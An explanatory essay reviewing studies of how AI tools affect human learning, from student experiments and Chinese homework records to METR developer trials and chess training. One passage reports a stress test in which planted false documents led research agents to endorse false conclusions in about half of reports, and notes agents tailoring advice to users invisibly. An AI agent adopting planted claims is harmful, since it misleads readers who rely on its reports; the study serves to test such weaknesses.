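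The first test also has a problem with cheating. Students weren't allowed to look anything up, but the share who later admitted doing so was 10 percentage points higher among those with AI access, and supervisors caught more of them too. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the immediate gain. When they left out everyone who admitted cheating, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 SD, though that comparison is no longer strictly random. The second test is the better guide, because nobody reported or observed any cheating there.

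Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, but AI changed how they used the time. Students with access spent a smaller share of it on writing and note-taking (down 5.3 percentage points from 53.4%) and a larger share on searching and reading (up 4.4 points from 44.5%). This shift of less than two minutes seems too small to explain the gain by itself, even though about a third of the group never used the tool, which lowers the average. Explanations may matter more, because asking ChatGPT to explain a concept was the most common use. Students with access also enjoyed the session more, by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10.

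Contractor and Reyes propose a simple model of what happened. Reading and writing both build knowledge, and AI makes each minute of reading more productive because students can ask about what they don't understand. But students can also have AI write the essay. Their own effort then no longer improves the essay, so they put in less effort and learn less from the reading too. On average, students seem to have gained more from the explanations than they lost by handing over the writing.

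### The students who let ChatGPT write

To see whether the two kinds of use led to different results, a research assistant read the students' conversations with ChatGPT and classified the users. 61% were augmentation users, who asked for explanations or feedback, 9% were automation users, who had ChatGPT do the work, and 27% did both. The table shows how far each group was ahead of the students without AI, in standard deviations.

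| | Augmentation users (46) | Mixed users (20) | Automation users (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test right after | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| First essay, with AI | 0.09 | 0.89 | 1.50 |
| Test a week later | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.24 |
| Second essay, without AI | 0.23 | 0.25 | −0.14 |

The automation users handed in by far the best essays, but a week later their lead was gone. The last column describes seven people, too few to prove that letting AI write destroys learning. They also chose to work this way and spent about a third less time on reading and searching than the augmentation users, so they may have cared less about the topic from the start.

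The size of that group also depends on who or what classifies the users. In the July version, a language model read the conversations and classed 32% of users as automation users. This larger group's lead on the essay vanished as well, but its students still scored 0.19 SD above the others on the second test, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The loss of the essay lead is therefore the firmer finding, and it is unsurprising, because ChatGPT wrote much of the first essay and none of the second.

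The mixed users let ChatGPT write part of their essays, and a detection program attributed 57% of their text to AI, yet they did at least as well on both tests as the people who only asked for explanations. If Ines gets a first draft of her half-page summary from a chat assistant and also asks it about everything she doesn't follow, this study gives her no reason to expect to learn less.

AI access seems to have helped the weakest students least. In the July version, the quarter with the lowest grades gained about 0.05 SD on the first test, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 SD for the other quarters. The pattern was similar when students were grouped by admission test scores. Each quarter contains only about 50 students, so these figures are rough, and the weakest students at a selective college are still fairly strong. But the result resembles that of the Python course, where the children who already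 understood loops gained most from Codex. Students may need some prior knowledge to ask a useful question or follow the answer.

### What the students thought AI had done for them

After the second test, Contractor and Reyes asked the students how many questions they had got right and how many they would have got right in the other group. Students who hadn't been allowed to use AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points. Students who had been allowed to use it thought it had raised theirs by 3.0 points. The measured gain was 3.9 points.

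People who had just gone without AI overestimated its benefit about sixfold, while those with access were close on average, though individuals may still have misjudged it. Many of those with access answered that it had made no difference, and some had never opened ChatGPT. Students with access scored better than the others but rated their knowledge of the topic no higher.

Most students had a sensible idea of how AI affects learning. In answers to an open question, 69% of those who named any effect on learning gave both a way AI helps and a way it harms, and 55% of all answers said the effect depends on how one uses it. Students mentioned explanations as a help and shortcuts as a harm, which is much the same distinction that Contractor and Reyes draw.

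### Why the two studies disagree

One team found that AI leads to shallower knowledge, and the other found that it raises test scores. Their experiments differed in at least four ways.

| | Melumad and Yun | Contractor and Reyes |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Assigned to learn from AI or from web links | Optional, alongside the web and a set text |
| Time | Mostly up to the participants | Up to 35 minutes, and most used it all |
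| Pay | The same for good and bad advice | Extra for correct answers and good essays |
| Measure | Written advice and people's own ratings | Tests and an essay without AI |

The time people spend probably matters most. Students at Middlebury had to stay for most of the hour, so they gained little by finishing early. Melumad and Yun's participants could stop whenever they felt they knew enough, and a clear summary gives people that feeling quickly. AI could therefore teach people more per minute and still leave them knowing less, because they spend fewer minutes. Contractor and Reyes warn about this and don't claim that AI will raise learning outside the laboratory. They also cite a study of Chinese secondary schools in which the pupils who lost most from AI were those who rushed through their homework.

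The difference may also be partly because Middlebury students could choose when to use ChatGPT. They could read the set text, search for an example and ask ChatGPT about one confusing paragraph. Participants whom Melumad and Yun assigned to ChatGPT had its summary and could ask it more questions, but didn't have to read anything else.

The studies also measure different things. Multiple-choice questions about carbon capture test knowledge of the main points, which a summary conveys well. Advice to a friend is better when it includes unusual details, which people find while browsing several websites. But the Middlebury essays also called for evidence and examples, and the AI group did better on those a week later. Melumad and Yun rely partly on self-ratings, and at Middlebury the students' own ratings showed none of the gain.

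Nobody has yet tested these explanations against one another. Contractor and Reyes could do so by letting half of the students leave whenever they liked. Ines is in some ways closer to Melumad and Yun's participants, because she has no set text, prizes or minimum time, but she did choose her own subject.

### Brain activity and essays

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the most famous study of AI and writing, but it is much smaller than either of these. Its 54 participants were split into groups that used ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, and they wrote essays in three sessions. The researchers recorded brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (EEG) and calculated how strongly the signals at different electrodes were connected. The connections were strongest in people without tools and weakest in people using ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group also felt the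 least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them.

In a fourth session, 18 of the participants switched conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and their brain connectivity was still lower in some respects. Those who had written alone used ChatGPT and remembered more. Kosmyna and colleagues took this as a sign that people who rely on AI build up a "cognitive debt".

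In a comment on this paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) think the evidence is too weak for that. They calculate that the study would have needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With the more usual 80%, the same calculation gives roughly 100, still nearly twice as many as took part. The evidence from the fourth session is weaker still, because people returned to essay questions they had already seen, so practice may explain some of the changes.

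Stanković and colleagues also found that the paper contradicts itself. It reports in one place that people who switched from ChatGPT to writing alone quoted their essays more accurately than those who switched the other way, and in another that they quoted them less accurately. The statistics are hard to check because Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 tests on pairs of electrodes without explaining how they chose the pairs. Weaker connectivity doesn't necessarily mean less thinking, since a change in attention or strategy could also cause it. The popular newspaper claim that ChatGPT damages the brain goes well beyond what the study measured. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* also cites scientists who warn against reading too much into the experiment.

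The finding about quotations is more believable because it agrees with other work. People remember words better when they produced them themselves, as in Slamecka and Graf's rhymes, and students who use ChatGPT for code also have trouble recalling their own lines. But quoting a sentence isn't the same as understanding the subject. Kosmyna and colleagues also asked people about their arguments, which would have been a better test of understanding, but according to Stanković and colleagues, they didn't report the answers. People who used a search engine quoted as well as people without tools, so using an outside aid doesn't by itself seem to make quoting harder.

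### When an agent returns the whole report

In all these experiments, people at least chose their own questions and read the answers one at a time. A research agent takes over more of the work. If Ines asks for a report on whether cutting prescriptions reduces resistance, the agent chooses the search terms, picks which of perhaps a hundred pages to open, and decides what to do when two studies disagree. She doesn't see the sources it rejected unless she looks through the search record, and even then she may learn little.

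*InterDeepResearch* (2026) presents an alternative design based on interviews with people who use such agents. One user of OpenAI's tool could see that it was searching or reading, but complained, "I don't know what specific content it's searching for or reading". This user and one other found it hard to trace a result in the finished report back to the step that produced it. Everyone in the study thought taking a more active part in the research would be useful.

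The list of searches may also fail to explain the report's conclusion. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) varied what an agent was told about the user and compared the results. The agent could research largely the same questions and still recommend different things to different users. If Ines mentions that she works in a hospital pharmacy, that could change the report's advice without visibly changing the list of searches.

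People have long started on a subject with a review article, where an expert has already done the searching and comparing. Like an agent's report, a review spares Ines the work of noticing that two studies disagree, and few people consider reading one a poor way to learn. But experts write reviews and other experts check them, whereas an agent writes its report for one reader, who asked for it because she doesn't know the subject.

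### False conclusions in research reports

How often these reports are wrong depends a great deal on the question and the agent. In *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research*, Azime, Belay and Tonja (2025) had OpenAI's and Google's research agents write surveys of work on language technology for Ethiopian, Nigerian and Kenyan languages, and compared them with surveys by human researchers. They found little outright misinformation, but the agents missed important work, attributed statements to the wrong source, cited social media posts, and tended to rely on other people's summaries instead of the original papers. The comparison was small and used tools from early 2025. The three researchers also did the rating themselves, and they had co-written the human survey on Ethiopian languages.

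A larger analysis, *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), by a team at the phone maker OPPO, sorted the faults in about 1,000 reports into 14 types. The agents mostly understood what they had been asked to do, but had more difficulty combining evidence from different sources and verifying it. Ines would have learned most from doing those steps herself, and they are also the hardest for her to see in an agent's report.

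In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how false sources affect research agents. They wrote documents that supported a false conclusion, made them look like work from real kinds of institutions, and planted them in the material the agents could find. Across 100 research tasks, none of the reports reached the false conclusion without a planted document, but an average of 54.7% endorsed it when there was a single one. Reports that merely mentioned the conclusion were not counted.

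Agents were nearly as likely to accept claims from a document at the bottom of the search results as from one at the top, and adding more false documents made little difference. The timing of the false document mattered more. About 40% of reports adopted its conclusion when the agent had it from the start, and considerably more did when it appeared just before the agent wrote the report.

Zhu and colleagues had also asked five AI models with web search to check each document separately, and all five judged every document misleading. So models that can recognise a false claim when checking it may still accept it during a long task. Telling the agent beforehand to verify its evidence reduced the number of false conclusions, as did having a second agent check the finished report, but neither prevented them all.

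This was a stress test, so it doesn't mean that half of all research reports are wrong. The documents were made to deceive, and most of the agents ran on models weaker than today's best, although Google's commercial research agent showed broadly similar weaknesses. But the web does contain convincing falsehoods, including about medicine.

A beginner is badly placed to catch such errors. Students whom Divekar and colleagues interviewed in earlier work said they couldn't check what a language model told them without knowing the subject, and couldn't get to know the subject without checking. Ines is better off than most beginners. She would probably notice a wrong dose, but she might not notice that a report had misread a study of bacterial genes.

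### Nobody has tested what readers learn from them

Researchers have measured how accurate and complete AI-written research reports are, but no published trial seems to have tested what people learn by reading them. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with summaries. A twenty-page report takes longer to read than a one-page summary and shows more of the disagreement between sources, but people may only skim it because of its length.

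A useful trial would give some people a research report on an unfamiliar question, some a review article, and some only a search engine. Half of each group would have a fixed time and half could stop when they liked. A week later, the researchers would test everyone without AI and give them a new study with a flaw discussed in the report, to see who notices it.

How much a reader learns from an AI-written report might well depend on what she already knows. If she doesn't yet know the field's terms, a good report could serve as a worked example and teach her more than an evening of clumsy searches. If she does, she might learn more by finding and comparing the studies herself.

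## Do the effects grow or fade over months and years?

Ines expects to spend a year or two on her website and her reading. Most experiments on AI and learning test people between a few minutes and a week after they practise, too soon to show what happens over that long. A small loss each evening might add up, or it might shrink as she gets better at using the tools. The one-week results are mixed. Contractor and Reyes found that gains lasted for students who asked AI for explanations and faded for those who had it write for them. People who have just lost access to AI also give up sooner than people who never had it. This effect can appear within minutes, but it is unclear how long it lasts.

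### Thirty months in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), one of the longest studies so far, used 30 months of records on 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 at ordinary schools in a county in central China. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked the pupils when they had started using generative AI. Hardly any had used it in autumn 2022, but about 80% had by the time of the survey. The pupils chose which tools to use, mostly general chat assistants such as Doubao and DeepSeek, and how to use them.

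The schools set weekly homework on an online platform that records when a pupil opens an assignment and hands it in. Pupils sit closed-book exams every month and a major entrance exam at the end of both junior and senior high school. The table shows how pupils who took up AI changed compared with pupils who never did. Scores are percentages of the average among pupils who weren't using AI.

| Outcome | Change | Time since starting with AI |
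|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% | 6 to 10 months |
| Time per assignment | −30% (from 64 to about 45 minutes) | 6 to 10 months |
| Monthly exams | −20% | 6 to 10 months |
| High-school entrance exam | −24% | 2 years or more |
| College entrance exam | −18% | 2 years or more |
| Either entrance exam | about −7% | All users, however recent |

Strömberg and colleagues couldn't assign AI at random, so they compared pupils who started using it in different months with pupils who never used it. Suppose pupils who started in October 2024 averaged 100 on the exams in September and 82 the following April, while pupils who never used AI went from 100 to 101. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, −18 − 1 = −19. The researchers did this for every starting month and averaged the results. Adding pupils who hadn't started yet to the comparison group hardly changed the estimate.

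This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything about the pupils that stays the same, such as a lasting difference in ability. It assumes that without AI the scores of both groups would have moved in parallel. The scores did move in parallel in the ten months before pupils started using AI, and the two groups' average exam scores were only about 0.2% apart.

The loss on the monthly exams grew for about six months and then levelled off. Homework time fell over the same months, so pupils were probably still learning how to use AI to do their homework. On the entrance exams the loss took two years to reach its full size, but the second year of AI use didn't necessarily do more damage than the first. An entrance exam covers several years of material, and a pupil who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of it without AI.

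### Could the loss really be that large?

In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the Bank's Human Capital Project, praises the study but calls the fall in monthly exam scores, 1.4 standard deviations (SD), "extraordinarily large". If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil without AI would outscore about 92% of the AI users. For comparison, he cites a trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria in which pupils gained 0.31 SD.

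The effect is so large in SD partly because Strömberg and colleagues averaged each pupil's marks over seven to nine subjects. These averages vary much less between pupils than marks in one subject do, because strong and weak subjects partly cancel out, so the same fall is larger in SD. In maths alone, marks fell 22%, slightly more than the average across all subjects, but that was only 0.84 SD, which is still a very large effect.

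Demombynes also points out that something else could have both pushed pupils towards AI and lowered their marks. In parts of China, for example, many parents leave to work elsewhere, and their children's marks tend to drop. Strömberg and colleagues answer that only five pupils who weren't using AI lost more than 20% within six months, so such shocks can't explain most of the fall. Demombynes agrees, and expects the true effect to be at most somewhat smaller than estimated.

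The starting dates are a weaker point, because pupils had to remember them, in some cases almost three years later. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered for each app, but nobody knows how many did. The earliest group gave October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Everyone with two years of use must have started by June 2023, before Doubao existed and when few people in the county used AI. Strömberg and colleagues argue that dates that are too early would make the effect seem to develop more slowly without changing its full size. Their argument is reasonable for the monthly exams, but the 18% and 24% falls on the entrance exams depend on these early users. Those two figures also compare each pupil's entrance exam with a different kind of test, the last monthly exam before the pupil started using AI.

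The loss has shrunk over time. Pupils who had used AI for five months were about 25% behind in early 2023 and about 16% behind in June 2025. The October 2022 group shows the same trend, so the change isn't only due to different kinds of pupils starting later. Strömberg and colleagues think that pupils or teachers may be adapting. It is still odd that the loss was largest when the tools were weakest and ChatGPT was blocked in mainland China. Wrong starting dates may partly explain this.

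### Eight in ten users hurried through their homework

Pupils without AI rarely finished an assignment in under 50 minutes. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% did. Their homework marks were about as high as an AI tool would get on the same questions, but their exam marks were very low. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that these pupils were outsourcing their homework. Half of the longer-term users finished in under 45 minutes, which the researchers count as full outsourcing.

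Press accounts have misreported these figures. TechBriefly's *Students who relied on AI performed worse on later exams* (2026) attributes about 80% of the learning losses to pupils who rushed, but 80% is the share of AI users who rushed. Strömberg and colleagues don't calculate how much of the total loss those pupils account for. A widely read essay, *The 50 Percent Problem*, reports that half of all pupils had fully outsourced their homework by the end of the study, but that figure covers only pupils who had used AI for more than five months.

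The users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who spent as long, and got better homework marks. They had been no better at school beforehand. According to the essay, Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, took this to mean that AI isn't the problem, since users do as well as non-users when study time is held constant. The essay argues that holding time constant removes the main finding, because the harm came from students spending less time when they used AI.

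Richards describes how much pupils learn in an hour and the essay describes how much they learn in total, so both can be right. We can't tell from either what would have happened if the hurried pupils had spent longer, because nobody assigned the slower ones to take their time. The slower pupils were also a small minority. After five months of use, hardly any pupil spent more than 65 minutes on an assignment, while many non-users still did.

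The loss was about 5% for pupils who reported using AI for up to an hour a week and 30% for those who reported five hours or more. It was 24% in the top third of pupils and 16% in the bottom third, perhaps because homework had been teaching the stronger pupils more. The loss also varied by subject, from 9% in Chinese to an average of 27% in social sciences such as politics and geography.

### Word problems and graph problems

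A second long study relies on records instead of pupils' memories. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Sina Rismanchian, a doctoral student, and four employees of the publisher McGraw Hill analysed ten years of data from ALEKS, the company's maths program. They couldn't see who used AI, so they compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer back, but for a graph problem she would have to send a picture and then draw the solution with the program's own tools.

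After ChatGPT's release, students spent less and less time on word problems compared with graph problems. By autumn 2025 the drop had reached 27% among college students, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, while fifth-graders hadn't changed. The drop disappeared on supervised college placement tests, so students hadn't simply become quicker at word problems.

Students can practise in ALEKS and then take the placement test again. Their odds of solving a word problem, compared with graph problems, fell by 25% on supervised retakes but rose by 85% on unsupervised ones. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because a pandemic or a weaker year group would have affected both kinds of retake in the same direction.

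The 25% is a fall in the odds of solving a word problem. Someone who solves 80% of problems has odds of 4 to 1, and cutting those by a quarter leaves 3 to 1, or 75% solved. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* instead describes a drop from about 80% to about 60%. The estimate is also imprecise, since by the usual formula the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 43%.

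It is also unclear whether the loss grew. Rismanchian's team used a model that assumes a steady decline since ChatGPT's release, but a single drop with no further change fits the supervised answers almost as well. The widening gap in study time doesn't show that individual students are getting worse, because each year's students are different people and more of them may have started using AI. The students in the study-time data also weren't the ones who took the placement tests, so the researchers can't show that hurrying and forgetting happened in the same students.

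### A proofs course at Carnegie Mellon

Both long studies lack random assignment. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) used it, but only for part of a term. The study covered 153 students in a university course on writing mathematical proofs. After the first midterm, about half of them, chosen at random, got a chatbot and a tool that comments on a proof the student has already attempted. The others got both tools after the second midterm.

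In the weeks when only the first group had the tools, its homework scores were 2.56 points out of 100 higher than the comparison group's. On the second midterm, which everyone took without AI, that group scored 2.47 points lower after the researchers adjusted for earlier results. The plausible range is from 5.6 points lower to 0.7 higher, so the tools may have done nothing or a little harm, but they probably didn't help much. The course allowed other outside help with homework, so the comparison group may have used ChatGPT, which would make the tools look less effective than they would against no AI at all.

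Later, when everyone had both tools, students who sent the chatbot 100 more messages scored about 3 points lower on the third midterm. Students chose how much to ask, though, and the less confident ones asked more. The researchers adjusted for confidence and earlier marks but may have missed other differences. They ran out of money and stopped collecting data before the final exam, so we don't know whether the gap grew.

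### What the time saved has to be worth

A simple formula helps to compare these results:

learning = learning per hour × hours

If Ines spends 30% less time, she has to learn 43% more per hour to learn as much as before (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43).

| Time saved | Extra learning per hour needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 27% (college students' word problems) | 37% |
| 30% (Chinese homework) | 43% |
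| 50% | 100% |

The extra learning per hour needed to make up for shorter study time rises faster than the time saved. Large gains are possible, since physics students with Harvard's AI tutor gained about twice as much as those in class. But that tutor was designed for one lesson. The Middlebury students, who used ordinary ChatGPT as they pleased, learned about a quarter more than those without it in the same time. At that rate, they could have stopped 20% earlier and still learned as much as the students without it, but not 30% earlier.

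The formula also makes the Chinese result less puzzling. Pupils there studied for 42 to 44 hours a week, 35 of them in class and the rest on homework. AI saved them 2.2 to 2.8 hours, only 5 or 6% of the total. If they learned equally much in every hour, their exam scores should have fallen by about 6%, far less than the actual 20%. But pupils probably also learn little while they are copying answers. If they copied all their homework and learned nothing from it, they would lose the learning from all seven to nine hours. That is about a fifth of their study time, which is close to the fall in their exam scores.

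This calculation is rough, because exam scores don't rise in proportion to hours. Strömberg and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Homework is a form of practice testing, which teaches more per hour than most ways of studying, and pupils who skip it may follow less in class. In either case, the time Ines saves is a poor measure of what she loses, because the time she still spends may teach her less too.

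AI doesn't always leave people worse off. In *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026) had 572 students study an unfamiliar topic with web browsing only, with AI, or with AI and advice on using it. The topic was Esperanto, according to *AI in the Classroom* (2024), their plan for the experiment. Students read for 15 minutes, practised for about 20 and then took a paid test without help. Those with AI tried fewer practice questions but did about as well on average, so the chatbot's help roughly made up for the missed practice. Students who pasted the practice questions into the chatbot got through more of them but did worse on the test. High-achieving women who had received advice seemed to benefit most. A single session can't show whether the results would be the same over a whole term.

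One small comparison, *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, covers a term. An economics lecturer at UMass Amherst taught the same course to two groups, 57 students in all, and let only one group use AI. Those students reported spending less time on the course outside class, and their exam results were similar to the other group's. If these results were reliable, the students using AI would have learned more per hour. But the lecturer didn't assign students to the groups at random, the times are the students' own estimates, and students in the other group could also use AI for their take-home essays.

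### Doctors who got used to the help

Ines can't lose programming skills she has never had, but she might lose skills in her own profession. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether experienced doctors get worse at their job after working with AI. The study covered 19 doctors at four centres in Poland who performed colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a camera. They had started using an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but still did some examinations without it.

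Budzyń and colleagues measured how often the doctors, working without AI, found adenomas, growths that are removed because they can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after. That is about six fewer patients in every hundred.

Three months seems a short time for people to lose a skill they have practised for years. The doctors may have become less watchful because they expected the system to point things out, in which case their skill might return quickly. The study had no random assignment or comparison group, and the season and the patients examined without AI may have differed before and after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found no other direct evidence of such a loss. A journal commentary, *Long-term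 learning and not deskilling*, reaches the opposite conclusion based on a study by Okumura and colleagues, which it calls a reassuring signal. So Ines has some reason to worry about her pharmacy work if she starts to rely on AI there, but the evidence is thin.

### From compulsory homework to a free evening

The Chinese pupils were assigned their homework, and copying it got them better marks. Ines codes after work by choice and has no marks to gain. An adult who wants to learn has less reason to skip the part that teaches her. But Ines also wants her colleagues to have a working form, and on evenings when that matters more to her than learning, she is in much the same position as a pupil who just wants to hand something in.

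The pupils had a fixed amount of work, so AI cut their hours. Ines is more likely to have a fixed amount of time, such as two evenings a week. If an agent builds the form in 20 minutes and she goes on to the next feature, she still works the same hours. She then learns as much as she would have without the agent if an hour of directing it teaches her as much as an hour of writing code. If she stops once the form is built, she has to learn much more per minute to match that.

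Ines also has no lessons to rely on. A pupil who learned nothing from homework would still have 35 hours of lessons a week, but Ines has only her evening study.

More freedom doesn't seem to protect people either. In the ALEKS records, the youngest pupils didn't change how they worked, while the oldest changed a lot. Rismanchian's team attributes this to older students doing more of their work alone and unsupervised. Those students still had to do the exercises, so the pattern may not hold for people who study by choice.

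All the tools in these studies answered questions, but students still had to copy the answers across. Agents that operate a browser could do that too, and Rismanchian's team expects them to make even graph problems easy to hand over. A study of agents over the same length of time might find larger losses, unless people also keep getting better at using the tools, as the shrinking loss in China may suggest. But the Chinese pupils had monthly exams and teachers who could adapt along with them, while Ines would have to notice on her own that she was falling behind.

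## Can learners tell when they have stopped learning?

A teacher who sees that a pupil is lost can go back a step or take the calculator away. Ines is learning on her own, so she has to notice when she doesn't understand something, and then choose to work on it herself even though an agent could finish it in a minute. If learners did both reliably, they would delegate only what they didn't want to learn, and it would hardly matter how much an agent could do. The research suggests that people often misjudge what they know, and that some who judge it correctly delegate anyway.

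### A clear explanation at eleven at night

Suppose the agent has built the login for Ines's site, and she asks how it works. The explanation is short and well written. She follows every sentence and thinks she understands logins, but she has only found out that the text was easy to read.

Psychologists call this ease "fluency", and people tend to mistake it for knowledge. In Bjork and Bjork's terms, people confuse retrieval strength, how easily something comes to mind, with storage strength, how well they have learned it. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) applies this to AI tutors, arguing that students will give high ratings to features that spare them useful effort, such as immediate answers and smooth conversation. The experiments it draws on are older than AI tutors, including one by Koriat and Bjork that found strong overconfidence when material felt fluent.

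Searching the internet also seems to make people overestimate what they understand. In nine experiments published in 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil gave people questions such as how a zipper works. According to Fisher, half of them looked up the answers online, and the other half read the same answers without searching. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without help. The searchers rated themselves higher, even when their searches had turned up nothing useful. Fisher concludes that people mistake information they can look up for information they know. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reports the same effect in four more experiments.

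Adrian Ward checked whether people's high ratings of themselves were accurate by comparing them with test results. According to The Psychologist, people who had just used Google on a test predicted higher scores for themselves on a second test without it than people who had worked from memory did, but they scored no higher.

AI may not have the same effect. In Fisher's experiments, people who read a ready-made text rated their knowledge lower than people who searched, and a research agent gives Ines a ready-made text. She might still feel that she had searched, because she typed the request, but nobody seems to have tested this. The experiments on AI and reading also show little sign that people overrate what they learned. Melumad and Yun's participants thought they had learned less from ChatGPT than from Google, and the Middlebury students with AI rated their knowledge no higher than the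 others did.

### Estimating a score that ChatGPT helped to earn

People judge their own work less accurately when they have done it with AI. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 246 people attempted 20 logic problems from the admission test for American law schools and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They solved about three more problems than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI, but they overestimated their score by about four. People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but less accurate in judging their own performance. A second experiment with 452 people, which rewarded accurate estimates and included a group without AI, found the same pattern.

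Weak performers usually overestimate themselves on tests like this much more than strong ones do, which psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. Among people using ChatGPT the difference disappeared, and both groups tended to overestimate their scores.

Participants were estimating a result they had produced with AI, so their mistake doesn't show whether they had learned any logic. But Ines is also building her site with AI, and if it works, she may credit herself with more of it than she should, especially if she has become good at using agents.

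*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found a similar problem when people wrote plans and could ask an AI system for advice. The more confident people wrote more complete plans among those who declined the advice, but less complete plans among those who asked for it. People chose whether to ask, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

### Time saved, by feel and by the clock

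Programmers can misjudge how AI affects their speed, which should be easier to judge than understanding because it can be timed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen programmers worked on real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Economists had forecast a saving of 39% and machine-learning experts one of 38%, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

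The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR (2026) ran a larger experiment from August 2025, with 57 developers and newer tools. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the new ones. Both uncertainty ranges include zero. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by then, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. Lower pay may also have discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

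The update doesn't overturn the finding that developers misjudged their speed, and METR still warns that such self-reports can be quite unreliable. But a developer who kept believing that AI saved her 20% of her time was wrong in early 2025 and may have been about right a year later, because the tools had improved even though her judgment had not.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found the same kind of error in three experiments with 2,691 people. The tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming Olympic medalists, each took less than five minutes. People expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds on average, but it saved 7.5. On the easier half of the tasks, AI made them 10 seconds slower, mostly because writing the request took so long. Asked in advance, one group said they would use AI for 33% of the tasks, but a similar group that could choose freely used it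 for 47%.

Using AI didn't correct the error. In the third experiment, some people had to do two tasks with AI and others had to do them alone. Everyone then chose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were more inclined to believe that AI was faster. The experiment took place in a single session, so it doesn't show whether the habit lasts.

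None of this measures learning, but it affects how Ines decides when to give up practice to save time. If she overestimates the time saved, she will do it too often. Her estimate may be more accurate with a coding agent, because she has less to type and nothing to paste. She also saves much more time on a whole login than on a sum.

### Who gets it right

People judge some things accurately. When Yu and colleagues asked how long the tasks would take without AI, people guessed 99 seconds on average, and the tasks took 94. Balepur's students rated their understanding of the agent's code fairly accurately, and the Middlebury students who had access to ChatGPT gave estimates of its effect on their test scores that were close to the measured effect.

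These cases suggest that people judge better when they have recently done a task without AI. The Middlebury students made their estimate just after taking a test alone, and most people have had plenty of practice at small tasks like the ones in Yu's experiment. But working alone isn't enough, since METR's developers did about half their tasks without AI and still misjudged how AI affected their speed. They did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way.

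Ines is in the same position when she looks back on an evening with an agent. She knows what she built, but she can't compare that evening with one in which she would have built less and learned more.

### The chess players with a button

Even if Ines judges correctly, she still has to act on her judgement. The most direct evidence comes from a chess experiment that Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani published in 2025. According to Glessmer (2026), *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, they gave 216 chess club members twelve weeks of online training at home. The players had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. They received $10 for taking part and could earn up to $150 in bonuses.

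According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, Poulidis's description of the platform, everyone played against a program adjusted to their level. An alert marked positions that offered an important opportunity, without revealing the move. After the player moved, the program either confirmed the choice or showed the better move and explained it. A randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted.

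Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players with the button improved by 30% over the twelve weeks, and those without it by 64%. Both groups improved more than club members who hadn't taken part, though that comparison wasn't randomized. The button helped players win training games at first, but players without it eventually caught up in those games. Knowledge at Wharton adds that the gap in learning remained weeks after the training ended, which few other studies of AI and learning have checked.

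The players didn't limit their use of the button well. They pressed it about five times a game in the first week and eleven times in the last, when they asked for a move every three or four turns. They also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that using the button made their successes feel less like their own.

The chess players knew that the button was bad for them. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." According to INSEAD Knowledge, skilled players fared no better than beginners. The button did much less harm to the learning of players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but they still learned less than similar players without it. That is discouraging for Ines, who might hope that wanting to learn would protect her.

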